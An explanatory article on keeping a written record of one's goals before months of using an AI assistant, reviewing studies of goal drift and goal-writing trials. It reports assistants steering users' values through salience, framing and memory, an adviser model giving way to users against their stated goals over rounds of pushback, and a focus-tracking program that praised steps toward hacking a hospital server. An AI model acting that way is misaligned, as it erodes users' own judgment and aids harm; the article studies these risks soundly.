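# Writing down your own goals before long-term use of an AI assistant

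## The proposal and the problem it answers

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. People use these programs for coding and office work, but also for questions about their health, relationships and what to do with their lives. Many assistants remember details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. A *long-running assistant* is one that a single person uses for months, usually with this kind of memory.

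Someone who brings personal questions to an AI assistant over a long period may come to describe their goals in terms the assistant supplied. One proposed safeguard is to write the goals down before starting to use the assistant, keep the document safe, and compare later views with it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) briefly gives the core of this idea. It recommends outlining "personal goal baselines" before using AI extensively, then holding periodic sessions to review current goals without AI input.

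The advice follows from how Chin and colleagues define control, which is the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a person can lose control to a chatbot far short of superintelligence if it interferes with how they set goals. They add that a person whose desires have drifted feels the change as a shift in authentic preference. If that is right, introspection will not reveal the drift, and the person needs a record of their goals from before it started. Chin and colleagues offer these ideas as a starting point for discussion and did not test them.

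### The procedure

Spelled out in full, the proposal has four steps:

1. Before regular use begins, the person writes down what they want, what they value and why, in their own words and without an assistant's help, and dates the page.
2. They store the page where nobody, themselves included, can alter it unnoticed.
3. On dates fixed in advance, say every three months, they answer the same questions again with the assistant closed, and only then open the old page.
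4. Where they have changed their mind, they add a dated note with the reason and leave the original text alone.

Writing the page before using the assistant matters because a page written after two months of use may already contain the influence it is meant to help detect (a *contaminated baseline*). Fixed dates for checking matter because drift that feels authentic raises no doubts, so a person who waits for doubts may never check. The page has to be on paper or on disk because people misremember their earlier views.

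A busy person writing down their goals would skip the reasons for them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize describing people by ranked preferences, which record what someone chose but not why. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in such a ranking whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. They also warn that free text can fill up with slogans, which may express a considered position or only signal membership of a group. "I want to know by the end of a shift how each patient is coping" is therefore a better entry than "I value caring for others", because it gives a later reader something to check.

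### Lena's two numbers

In January, before she starts using an assistant, a hypothetical nurse named Lena rates "staying in ward nursing" 6 out of 7 and writes down why. In October she answers the same question and rates it 3.

In one history that fits, her ward loses staff over the spring, and she spends more of each shift on paperwork and less with patients. She talks to colleagues who have moved to community nursing and visits one of them at work. By October she knows things about her job and herself that she did not know in January. Over those months she uses the assistant only for letters and a tax form.

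In another version, the ward has hardly changed. Lena talks to the assistant most evenings, often about tiredness, and it keeps bringing up pay: what agency nurses earn, what a clinic across town offers, how far her salary lags behind prices. Every figure is correct. By October she thinks of herself as an underpaid professional who has put off a decision.

The drop from 6 to 3 is the same in both histories, so Lena cannot tell from it alone which one she has lived through. Below, a *legitimate change* is one that passes a stated test, for example that Lena would accept how it came about. *Induced drift* is a change that the assistant's influence produced and that fails the test.

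### Evidence and restraint

A page like Lena's can serve two different purposes. One is as a *goal record*, which is evidence of what she wanted in January and why. She can read it in October, disregard it and resign the next morning. The record is still good if she wrote it honestly and nobody has changed it since.

Suppose she had added a line: "If I decide to leave the ward, I will wait three months and talk to my sister before I hand in my notice." That makes the page a *precommitment statement*, a goal record that also sets out what should happen if she later acts or speaks against it. It is meant to restrain a future Lena, and it does so equally in both histories. The three months give her time to notice if the assistant's emphasis on pay moved her, but they keep her in a job she has good reason to leave if the ward really has got worse. Holding a person to recorded goals in that second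 case is *lock-in*, the main drawback of the restraining version.

Chin and colleagues recommend only the evidential version. In their framework, being unable to change one's goals is one way of losing control, which is a reason for caution about going further. A precommitment statement that nobody could ever revoke would cause one kind of loss while guarding against another.

### How an assistant can move a goal without a false statement

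An assistant can influence Lena through the facts it raises, the words it offers and the details it remembers.

When a user tells an AI assistant "I had an awful night shift", the reply has room for a few points. It could cover a change of rota, a conversation with the ward manager, a specialist course or the salary at the clinic across town. All of these may be true and useful, but when she next asks herself how much she wants to stay, she will have in mind the ones that the assistant has raised repeatedly. Psychologists call this prominence *salience*.

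A toy calculation shows how much a change in salience alone could change a rating. Suppose Lena scores five features of her job out of 7: patients 7, colleagues 6, the skill she is building 5, hours 3 and pay 1. Her overall rating is the average of whichever three features are on her mind. In January these are patients, colleagues and skill, and (7 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 6. In October they are skill, hours and pay, and (5 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 3. Her rating has halved, although she has not changed her opinion of any feature. People don't rate careers by averaging three numbers, and a colleague with a mortgage could have brought pay to mind just as easily. But the example shows why her January reasons are worth having, because they let her see that patients headed her list then and have since dropped off it.

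The choice of words, usually called *framing*, works differently. After Lena sits with a dying patient, the assistant might call what she did unpaid emotional labour or the heart of what she trained for. Both descriptions are defensible. If she repeats the first for some weeks, it becomes her own way of talking. Edelman and colleagues point out that after extended dialogue it grows hard to tell the preferences a user would have reported unprompted from options that a model suggested and the user accepted. They also describe *value collapse*, a slide from rich values towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. Pay is an obvious candidate because it comes as a number, unlike being good with frightened patients.

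A little evidence suggests that people will accept a machine's description of their values over their own. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study in which people chatted casually with a bot for some weeks and then spent a two-hour interview examining the values it had inferred about them. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which reports results from the same interview method, participants compared a chart of their values based on their own questionnaire answers with one the AI had inferred, and 5 of 20 preferred the AI's. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of about 0.58), so the AI's chart was not simply a copy of the person's own. However, the group was small, the AI's chart may sometimes have been the better one, and preferring a chart does not show that a person would change their goals.

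Memory makes the other two influences last longer. If a user makes a passing remark one grumpy evening in February and the assistant stores it as "considering better-paid work", that remark can still shape its answers in June. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term Measurements* that memory, personalisation and people's readiness to treat chatbots as human make the long-term risks larger than those of earlier technologies. They are especially concerned about persuasion that happens in small amounts over many sessions, because it is harder to detect.

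### What 1.5 million conversations can and cannot show

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is only partly relevant here. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first screened out conversations where the issue rarely arises, such as purely technical ones, and a larger Claude model rated the rest.

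One thing it rated, on a four-level scale, was *value judgment distortion potential*. This distortion occurs when users delegate moral judgments and their understanding of their values to the AI. At "none", the assistant helps users clarify their own values. At "mild", users occasionally ask for its opinion on values and it may subtly influence them, but they keep authority over their values. At "moderate", they regularly use it as an arbiter of right and wrong. At "severe", they systematically hand moral judgment over to it.

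According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 conversation in 2,100 was rated severe, about 1 in 210 moderate and about 1 in 70 mild. The moderate and severe cases came to 7,883 conversations. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts and seldom pushed back. The most common subject was the character or conduct of other people in the user's life, so these figures don't measure how often career goals shift. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, the model could still confuse mild cases with moderate ones.

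A transcript rarely shows what a person's values were beforehand, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's potential to distort them. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret, and found no cases involving value judgments. They caution against reading this as good news, because their method could only detect regret that a user voiced in the same conversation, and people can take years to notice that their judgment has been distorted.

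The study would probably have missed Lena, although Anthropic's summary includes an example very close to hers, of a person deciding whether to quit a job who begins to weigh titles or compensation above values they actually hold, such as creative fulfilment. The model rated each conversation separately, on a scale that measures how much judgment the user hands over. Lena asks about tiredness and shift patterns, and the replies mention pay among other things, so most of her evenings would probably be rated "none" or "mild". A hundred such evenings that all lean the same way would still get a hundred low ratings, with no January statement to compare them with. Sharma and colleagues describe looking at single conversations in isolation as a consequential limitation and call for work that follows users across sessions.

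Lena also cannot judge how well the assistant serves her by how satisfied she feels. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, and that models which remember a user's values might distort those values less. This is in tension with Mitchell and colleagues' worry about memory, though both could be right. An assistant that remembers why Lena loves the ward might bring it up at the right moment, while one that remembers only her complaint about money would bring up the complaint instead. The written record differs from both kinds of memory because Lena keeps it outside the assistant.

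### What nobody has measured yet

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues listed what researchers would need to see change over months: measures of how using a model changes people's behaviour, datasets of conversations over long periods, and training methods that account for long-term effects. Controlled studies typically last weeks. Of those the paper describes, several ran for three or four weeks and the longest for twelve, while Lena's two ratings were nine months apart. Companies hold most of the long-term data from ordinary use, and outside researchers cannot access it.

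More data would not fully solve the problem either. Mitchell and colleagues stress that a person's higher-level goals change over months anyway, as the person develops and their circumstances change. A method that flagged every change in Lena's goals would also flag the history in which she only learned more about her work.

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no trial of the full safeguard, in which people write down their goals, use an assistant for months and then return to what they wrote. The search did not cover medical databases or the news, so such a trial may exist.

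The closest experiment found is a preregistered study with 200 adults, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026). In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a values questionnaire. In the middle round, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing, while a comparison group read a fixed AI-generated response instead. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports that conversation temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal focus. Because both groups saw AI-written text, the comparison isolates the effect of conversing from any effect of the text itself. The experiment tests one part of the proposal, the comparison of later answers with earlier ones, but it used brief conversations and a standard questionnaire rather than goals in the participants' own words. It is still unknown whether small, temporary shifts would add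 up over nine months of evenings like Lena's.

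## A workplace policy, a personal contract and an intention-tracking assistant

The full safeguard may be untested, but people already use parts of it. An AI policy organisation makes its staff think before they open an assistant. One writer keeps a contract that Claude reads at the start of every session. Researchers in South Korea and the United States built a program that has people state what they intend to do at the computer and then checks whether they are doing it. In each case the user's own words are supposed to come first. The assistant sees more of those words in some cases than in others, and anyone who writes a goal record also has to decide how much of it to show the assistant.

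### A rule about who thinks first

GPAI Policy Lab published *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, its internal policy on AI use, in 2026 as a first version and invited criticism. Its staff use AI every day, but for reasoning and analysis they must work out a plan and arguments alone before asking an AI to test or rephrase them. They may use AI first for translation, formatting and research.

Staff also may not ask an AI for a value judgment, such as whether to publish a note or who is right in a disagreement. They may ask how different schools of thought would approach a dilemma, or for arguments on both sides. They may get help wording a difficult message, but may not ask whether they are right to be annoyed with a colleague. Anyone who has spent more than 90 minutes with an AI on the same dilemma or consequential decision without talking to a human must stop. The limit does not apply to mechanical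 tasks such as debugging.

Tom David, who wrote the post, thinks willpower is not enough, because people often don't notice their own judgment getting worse. Chin and colleagues make a similar argument about drifting goals and conclude that a person needs an earlier record. David relies on coworkers instead. The policy lists warning signs and says how to respond to them. Someone who notices a sign in themselves stops using AI for that task, resumes it unaided, and tells a coworker or manager. Someone who notices a sign in a coworker tells them directly and informally. If the pattern persists or affects several people, they raise it at a team meeting.

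Most of the individual signs depend on introspection. A person might find it hard to take a position before consulting an AI, or feel that the AI always agrees with them but be unable to recall a recent exchange that changed their mind. A more useful sign is that their written work stays as good while they get worse at defending it aloud. Any colleague can check this by asking a question in a meeting. Lena could try something similar by explaining to her sister, with the assistant closed, why she wants to leave the ward.

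Otherwise the policy would do little for her. If she talked to the assistant for 20 minutes on each of a hundred evenings, she would spend more than 33 hours with it without ever reaching the 90-minute limit. She never asks for a verdict either. Under the policy, asking for arguments on both sides is a good use, but pay could come up in those arguments every evening. Thinking first would help her only for as long as she remembered what she had thought, and the policy does not require anyone to write it down.

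Readers of the post had other objections:

- An AI can help two people understand each other. One reader, with a friend's permission, gave Claude a conversation in which they kept talking past each other, and found its diagnosis useful.
- Venting to an AI need not replace a talk with the team. People often raise a grievance more constructively after they have vented to someone uninvolved, and in some teams nobody is uninvolved.
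- A writer could usefully spend far more than 90 minutes taking a draft through rounds of AI criticism.
- The think-first rule is ambiguous about someone who brings half-formed thoughts to an AI and asks it for related topics or recent papers.
- An AI is a fine arbiter if both sides agree to use one. The reader who argued this wondered whether the policy was an "office-political immune response" to that prospect.

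David rejected the last charge, saying he had never seen this type of document anywhere else. When a reader thought an emoji and some bold type made the policy look AI-generated, he replied that he had added the emoji by hand, and he agreed to remove it. The exchange suggests that appearance may be an unreliable way for people to recognise their own words later.

David did not take up the other objections in the thread, and they matter to his case. He reports no results from the policy. He argues that being somewhat too cautious probably does less harm than not being cautious enough. This argument is persuasive for thinking before prompting, which may take ten minutes. It is less persuasive for the ban on venting, if venting to an AI does sometimes lead to a better conversation with the colleague.

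### A contract mostly in Claude's wording

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, read the policy and wanted something more ambitious. They share the worry about decline but think working with an AI in the right way could also improve a person's thinking. In 2026 they posted a "metacontract" that covers all their academic work with Claude but leaves out emotions, relationships and personal situations. Claude reads it from a file at the start of each session.

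The purpose clause sets out what each side brings to a publication. Claude can examine large amounts of material at once, while the user has experience of the world outside text. Both are to work towards a future in which humans and machines flourish. The writer deliberately leaves flourishing undefined, arguing that people strive for different things over time, so any definition is probably wrong, and a correct one would probably become wrong. This is a good objection to a statement of goals that binds someone. It has less force against a dated page kept as evidence, because Lena's January answers still record what she wanted then, even if she wants something else by October.

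The writer allows Claude to make judgments but requires both sides to state an opinion on anything important and have it challenged. The human goes first. A change log records the date of each session, the model used and the work it did. When Claude resumes from a summary of an earlier session, it has to reread the contract, because the summary may have lost or altered what the user permitted.

Claude may also refuse to continue if it judges that the user is handing over the thinking. It records the refusal and its reasons in a friction log, which it reads in later sessions before continuing. Claude resumes work only once the user has corrected this, though the user can contest the refusal in the same log. The contract acknowledges that Claude's tendency to please people makes it an unreliable judge of this, and that it may refuse too rarely or too readily.

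The contract is nominally a stronger check than anything at GPAI Policy Lab, because the assistant can stop the work. But the user can delete the file, so the contract is a weak *commitment device*, an arrangement by which a person makes a later choice harder or impossible for themselves. Its rule about going first also has a gap, because when Claude asks for a first draft, the user may hand the drafting back with only minimal guidance.

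The writer discloses that two Claude models reworded most of the obligations and the protocol, while the purpose, the part most like a goal record, is "almost exclusively mine". Claude therefore worded most of the rules meant to protect the user's thinking from Claude. This does not show that Claude softened them, and some are strict, such as the duty to label every claim as quoted from a retrieved source, recalled from training or inferred. But someone rereading the contract a year later could not tell from the text alone which ideas the user started with and which came in with the rewording. If AI wording can shift the goals people write down, that is a real loss, but the user can easily prevent it by keeping the rough original next to the polished version.

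The metacontract is one person's experiment, which they first tried while writing the post that announced it. It shows that someone can set up such an arrangement, but gives no evidence that the arrangement protects their judgment.

### A program that holds people to what they typed

The third attempt does have a user study. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, describe the Intent Assistant, a desktop program built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The team, from KAIST and Yonsei University in South Korea and the University of Texas at Austin, first released the work in October 2025. A session runs as follows:

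1. The user types an intention, for example "study".
2. The model asks up to two questions, such as which subject and with what materials, and writes a clarified intention from the answers. The user can skip this step.
3. Every two seconds, the model compares the intention with a screenshot, the name of the program in use and any web address. It gives a distraction score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as off-task.
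4. If the user stays off-task for four seconds, a polite pop-up suggests going back, and it reappears every 30 seconds. When the user returns, the program praises them.
5. The user can mark a message as correct or incorrect. After an "incorrect", the model adds a short correction to the instructions it uses for later scoring.

The program has no built-in definition of what is productive. If someone types that they want to rest and watch videos, it treats a work messenger as a distraction.

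Twenty-two students and job seekers who reported at least moderate digital distraction used three programs for a week each, in random order. One was the Intent Assistant, another only logged activity, and the third was a simple reminder that asked for an intention, displayed it and repeated it every 25 minutes. Participants knew the programs only by colour, but they had heard that one included an AI assistant.

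| Average result | Logging only | Simple reminder | Intent Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off-task, as scored by the model | not measured | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Match between activity and intention, self-rated (1 to 5) | not measured | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Immersion in the work, self-rated (1 to 5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Freedom from disruption, self-rated (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

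The top row needs the most careful interpretation, even though it looks the most objective. It uses the same kind of distraction score that triggers the pop-ups, so people may partly have learned to satisfy the score. The simple reminder also asked no clarifying questions, so the model may have scored those sessions against vaguer intentions. In a separate test on constructed sessions, clarification alone raised the model's accuracy from 80.5% to 87.1%, so some of the gap could come from better measurement. The score correlated only weakly with people's own ratings (about −0.2), but those ratings, which don't depend on the model, show a difference in the same direction.

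The middle column, the simple reminder, is the most relevant to a goal record. People reported more immersion with it than with logging alone, although the difference was borderline. In interviews, 17 of the 22 said that typing an intention into the reminder had itself helped them act deliberately. No model watched the screen in this condition, so any benefit came from writing an intention and seeing it again. The study cannot separate the effects of writing and seeing, and it measured focus in sessions averaging 46 minutes, not whether people's goals stayed their own.

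The Intent Assistant also had drawbacks. Nine of the 22 participants complained that it interrupted their work or added to their load. Participants marked 50 of the 161 judgments they gave feedback on as incorrect. They chose when to respond, so these figures don't give the overall error rate, but the model clearly misjudged some legitimate work. One participant turned the program off for anything involving payments because it sent screenshots to a server.

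More disturbingly, the researchers also report that when the stated intention was to hack into a hospital server, the program praised steps towards it and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction. They suspect that the model's usual refusals did not apply because its task was to judge whether activity matched an intention, not to carry out the hack.

That literalness would also cause trouble over longer periods. Someone who leaves a study task after ten minutes to browse shoes has probably lapsed, and can press the stop button if they have changed their mind. But someone who leaves a career goal after nine months may have learned something. If a program treated every departure from Lena's January page as a distraction and reminded her every 30 seconds, it would lock her into the goals she had in January.

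The clarifying questions raise a different problem. One participant typed only that they would draft an ethics application, and was glad that a question about which part made the rough plan concrete. But the program then scores activity against text that the model composed from the answers. This hardly matters for 46 minutes of drafting, though it would if Lena typed "I want to be happier at work" and the assistant gave her a choice between better hours and better pay. Neither option includes her patients, so the clarified goal wouldn't either.

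### A known goal can still give way

An assistant can stop serving a goal without changing its wording. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces a test of this called GoalPref-Bench, with 250 scenarios in which someone genuinely wants a long-term goal but strongly prefers something that works against it. In one, a person wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme fitness challenges to gradual training. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the full scenarios from short outlines.

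Kelley and Riedl then ran ten-round conversations in which one copy of a model, Qwen3 235B, played the adviser and another played the user. The simulated user pushed back each time, played down the difficulties and asked for an easier way. Another model compared each reply with the adviser's opening advice and recorded whether the adviser was now accommodating the user's preference at the expense of the user's goal. The test had three versions. In the first, the adviser had no information about the user's personality or background. In the second, it received a short profile. In the third, it received the profile and the user also included personal experience in every objection.

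The adviser became more likely to give way over the ten rounds. Kelley and Riedl report a coefficient of 0.35 per round on the log-odds scale. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and each round multiplied the odds of giving way by e^0.35, or about 1.42. If the adviser had a 10% chance of giving way in one round, it would have about a 14% chance in the next. The profile alone made no detectable difference. Personal objections had a coefficient of 1.53 compared with impersonal ones, which multiplies the odds by about 4.6 and would raise a 10% chance to about 34%.

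The adviser in these conversations knew the user's goal. It was instructed to help the user achieve it, and was given facts the user didn't know and an explanation of why honest advice would help. In effect, it had seen the record, and it still drifted. Its instructions also included an explanation of why agreeing would be tempting and a request for a balanced reply, which may have encouraged compromise. Kelley and Riedl did not test an adviser that lacked the goal, so they can't rule out that knowing it slowed the drift.

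The multi-round test is also limited because it covered one model talking to a copy of itself, with a third model as judge. Real users may push back less stubbornly than a model instructed to keep objecting. Each scenario also stipulates that the person still wants the long-term goal, so the assistant is always wrong to give way. But when Lena says in June that she no longer cares about staying on the ward, an assistant that has her January page must still guess whether this is a passing preference or a new goal.

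Knowing about the user does not always make a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl compared nine models' answers to single requests for personal advice, with and without a user profile. A judge picked the profiled answer as more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27% of pairs, so the profile usually made a model more willing to question it. The profiles contained traits such as age and personality, not goals, so this is only weak evidence of how a model would use a page like Lena's.

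### Whether to show the assistant the page

There is a reasonable case for showing the assistant your written goals. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 recommendations from 106 papers on how people interact with AI agents and similar programs. One is to store users' goals and values in memory, as well as their past actions. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that models which remember a user's values might distort them less.

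The team judged that current products don't do this well. Three evaluators rated nine of them, including ChatGPT and Claude, on a scale from −2 (violates the principle) to +2 (follows it). The average was −0.50 for storing goals and values and −1.22 for actively preventing unhealthy dependency. These are a few researchers' judgments, but they give Lena little reason to assume that an assistant will look after her goals unprompted.

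Zhu and colleagues also recommend that assistants track users' preferences from their behaviour rather than rely on fixed initial statements, partly because earlier research found that preferences stated at the start of a session often diverge from what people then do. This makes sense for keeping an assistant useful, since serving last year's goals would be a kind of lock-in, but it works against detecting drift. If months of talk about pay have changed what Lena asks about, an assistant that tracks her behaviour will come to represent her as someone who cares about pay. In October, that representation will match her own view, and neither will show what she wanted in January. This is one reason for her to keep a copy of the page outside the assistant's memory.

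Showing the assistant the page makes her later answers less informative, even if the original stays safe in a drawer. Suppose the assistant uses the page well and reminds her most evenings that she values her time with patients. In October, with the assistant closed, she writes that she values her time with patients. This answer was supposed to be independent of the assistant. She may still mean it, but she may also be repeating a sentence the assistant has shown her a hundred times. Her two answers match in either case, so she learns much less from the match than she would have if she had never shown the assistant the page.

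If she withholds the page, she loses some tailored help. She can recover part of it by telling the assistant about particular aims when she needs something done. For example, she can say in her own words that she wants to find a course in palliative care, without sharing everything she wrote about her life. Noting on a separate sheet what she told it and when would help. If a phrase from one of those requests turns up in her October answers, she will know that she also gave it to the assistant.

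No study has compared people who show an assistant their goal record with people who keep it private, so the choice depends on which mistake is easier to undo. If Lena withholds the page in January and finds by October that the assistant would have been more useful with it, she can share it then. If she shares it in January, she can later delete it from the assistant's memory, but she can't undo any influence it had on her answers over those nine months. That favours keeping the page from the assistant at least until the first comparison.

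## Students who wrote down their goals

Studies much larger than the test of the Intent Assistant have looked at what happens when people write down their goals without an AI program. Most took place at universities, where students spent a few hours writing about the lives they wanted and how to get there. These studies test the first step of the safeguard, writing the page, although the researchers were hoping to improve grades and reduce dropouts.

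### Why a written goal might help

Much of this work builds on goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from studies of performance at work. It predicts that people do better with a specific, difficult goal than with an instruction to do their best. A clear goal leads people to focus on relevant tasks over others, try harder, persist for longer and look for better methods. "Finish the palliative care course by September" is a more specific goal than "become a better nurse".

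Under the theory, a goal works only if people are committed to it and able to reach it. They also need feedback on how they are doing, so a large goal works better when they break it into smaller ones. Merely listing goals rarely changes anything. Locke and Latham also expected a goal to improve performance only at the task it concerns, so a resolution to exercise more should not raise anyone's exam results.

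The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer contributed the *if-then plan*, or implementation intention, which sets out in advance when, where and how a person will act. Lena's might be "If I get home before four on a Tuesday, I will read a chapter of the course book." In *Writing about personal goals and plans regardless of goal type*, Schippers, Morisano and colleagues (2020) cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in support of such plans. They also cite one by Harkin and colleagues (2016), who pooled experiments on monitoring progress and concluded that it is an effective strategy and that getting people to do it more often is likely to change their behaviour.

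This complicates the use of a goal record as evidence, because people who monitor their progress treat the goal as fixed. If rereading the January page strengthens Lena's commitment to the ward, it will do so even when she has good reason to leave. Even a record used only as evidence could cause a little lock-in. Lena should be able to keep this effect small by checking once a quarter and writing new answers before she opens the old page, though none of the studies below measured it.

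### An exercise in eight steps

In 2010, Morisano, Hirsh and colleagues, in *Setting, Elaborating, and Reflecting on Personal Goals Improves Academic Performance*, tested an online exercise adapted from an earlier one by the psychologists Jordan Peterson and Raymond Mar. Students worked through it in about two and a half hours:

1. They wrote freely, against the clock, about their ideal future, qualities they admired in others, things they wanted to learn and habits they wanted to improve.
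2. From this they drew seven or eight specific goals and gave each a label and a short description.
3. They ranked the goals, gave their reasons for pursuing each one and judged whether they could reach it in the time they had set.
4. They described how achieving each goal would affect their own lives and other people's.
5. They broke each goal into smaller ones and chose concrete strategies.
6. They listed likely obstacles and ways round them.
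7. They set benchmarks for measuring progress.
8. They rated how committed they were to each goal.

The students answered the questions on a web form, with no chatbot to suggest answers. They wrote 2,811 words on average and later received a copy by email. Their answers were close to a goal record in content, but the students never answered the same questions again, so nobody could compare their later goals with the earlier ones.

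### McGill, Rotterdam and Toronto

Morisano and colleagues ran their study at McGill University in Montreal. Schippers and colleagues followed four successive intakes at a business school in Rotterdam. *Goal Setting, Academic Reminders, and College Success* (Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2019) reports the largest randomised trial of the three, run at a suburban campus of the University of Toronto with materials that Peterson supplied. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' results vary.

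| | McGill | Rotterdam | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 85 with a grade average below B who felt they were struggling | About 2,900 first-year business students | 1,492 taking introductory economics |
| Who wrote about goals | 45, chosen at random | Everyone who started in 2011 or 2012 | 60%, chosen at random |
| Who did not | 40, who answered questionnaires, wrote about past experiences and took a career-interest test | Everyone who started in 2009 or 2010, with no substitute task | 40%, who took a personality test |
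| Outcome | Grade average in the following semester | Credits earned in the first year, out of 60 | Average course mark that year, out of 100 |
| Result, writers against others | 2.91 against 2.46 | 39.5 against 32.3 | 66.6 against 66.8 |
| Effect size | 0.50 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

The two McGill groups started with nearly the same grade point average, 2.25 and 2.26. The goal writers' average then rose by 0.66 and the others' by 0.20, a difference of 0.46 grade points. All the goal writers kept a full course load, while eight of the 40 others dropped below it, and two of those eight left the university. These are large differences for a few hours of writing. However, the difference in grade gains was only just statistically significant, and the improvement appeared only among native English speakers. In groups this small, a few students having a good or bad semester can change the averages a lot.

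The Rotterdam study was large but did not assign students at random, so anything else that changed between 2010 and 2011 could have contributed to the gain. Students who started in 2012 also needed all 60 credits to avoid expulsion, whereas earlier intakes had needed 40. The stricter rule can't explain most of the difference, because the 2011 intake studied under the old rule and still earned about six credits more than its predecessors. Schippers and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't support causal conclusions.

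They also report that students who completed all three stages of the Rotterdam exercise earned 42.3 credits on average, while those who completed none earned 8.7. Dropout could explain much of this gap even if the exercise did nothing. Someone who earns fewer than nine credits in a year has probably more or less stopped studying, and is then unlikely to do an assignment about the future.

The Toronto trial avoids both problems. Its estimate for course marks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to +1.1 marks out of 100, so any average benefit was very small. Half of the Toronto writers did a shortened exercise with an added message about the value of effort. Among those who did the full version, the upper end of the interval for first-year grade average is a gain of about 0.12, compared with 0.46 at McGill. The exercise also didn't improve second-year marks or the share of students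 who returned for their second year.

Half of the students who wrote down goals were also offered regular reminders by email or text message, with study tips, encouragement and, in some messages, mentions of the student's own goals. Only four students opted out, but the reminders had no detectable effect either. Dobronyi and colleagues then looked for benefits in subgroups, including men and students with weak school grades. Of 306 estimates, eight were statistically significant, compared with about 15 expected by chance, and five of the eight were negative.

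### Why the results differ

Sample size is probably a large part of the explanation. A study of 85 people can only detect a big effect, so when it finds one, the estimate tends to be too high. Dobronyi and colleagues list chance and an error in the data or analysis among the possible explanations for the McGill result.

The students also differed. The McGill study recruited people who had been at university for a while and said they were struggling, whereas most of the Toronto students had just arrived. Someone worried about failing plausibly gets more out of thinking about what they want. Dobronyi and colleagues could not identify an equivalent group, but they calculated how small it would have to be for their trial to miss the effect. They put the McGill effect at about 0.7 of a standard deviation, based on the goal writers' own gain, and their trial could detect an average effect of 0.07.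 If only struggling students benefited, the trial would miss the effect only if they made up less than a tenth of the sample (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). About three quarters of students at the campus had grade averages below the McGill cutoff, though not all of them would have described themselves as struggling.

Differences between the exercises seem less important. The Toronto version added questions about family, social life and a future to avoid, required a minimum number of words and left out the commitment rating. Dobronyi and colleagues consider these changes too small to eliminate a large effect. They also doubt that differences between the universities explain the different results, since both are selective and offer similar support.

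The Rotterdam findings are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the exercise took four to six hours, was part of a required course and ended with a public promise. A longer programme built into a course might have effects that a single session does not. An earlier Rotterdam paper by Schippers, Scheepers and Peterson (2015) also reported benefits, but it drew on the same data collection, so it adds little independent support.

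The Toronto trial deserves the most weight on whether one session of goal writing raises grades for students in general, and it found little or no effect. This weakens the case for the safeguard less than it might seem to, because Lena needs her page only to show her in October what she wanted in January. It could do that without motivating her or making her a better nurse. A strong effect on behaviour would even have complicated the comparison of her answers, because she would have had to account for the influence of writing the record.

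### A year of New Year's resolutions

Grades are a poor measure of whether people still care about the goals they wrote down. Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, which followed people's own resolutions for a year. Around New Year, 2,000 American adults typed in their main resolution and rated how enjoyable and engaging it was to pursue (*intrinsic motivation*) and how important and useful it was (*extrinsic motivation*). About every four months, they saw their original wording again, repeated the ratings and reported how well they had kept to the resolution.

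People rated importance higher (6.27 out of 7) than enjoyment (5.41), but only enjoyment predicted whether they kept going. People whose enjoyment in January was one standard deviation above average reported about 0.22 standard deviations more success in April, after controlling for importance. Later in the year, the figures were 0.10 and 0.08. Some decline was to be expected because the later estimates also controlled for how well people were already doing. All three figures for importance were close to zero.

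Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone considers their resolution important, so importance ratings vary too little to predict much. Woolley and colleagues checked this in a one-month study in China by equalising the spread of the two ratings, and enjoyment was still the better predictor. Another weakness is that people judged their own success, so the team also collected step counts from 439 people who wanted to walk more. Those who enjoyed walking one standard deviation more than average took about 1,250 more steps a day. However, they rated their enjoyment after the two weeks of walking, so walking more may have led them to enjoy it more. In a final experiment with a health app, the team randomly assigned people to focus on enjoyment or on usefulness, and the enjoyment group used the app more over the next day. That supports a causal effect, though over a far shorter period than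 a year.

The other caution is that only 577 of the 2,000 participants completed all four surveys, so the outcomes of the other 1,423 resolutions are unknown. Those who stayed had started out slightly less motivated than those who left, so the study did not simply retain the most motivated people.

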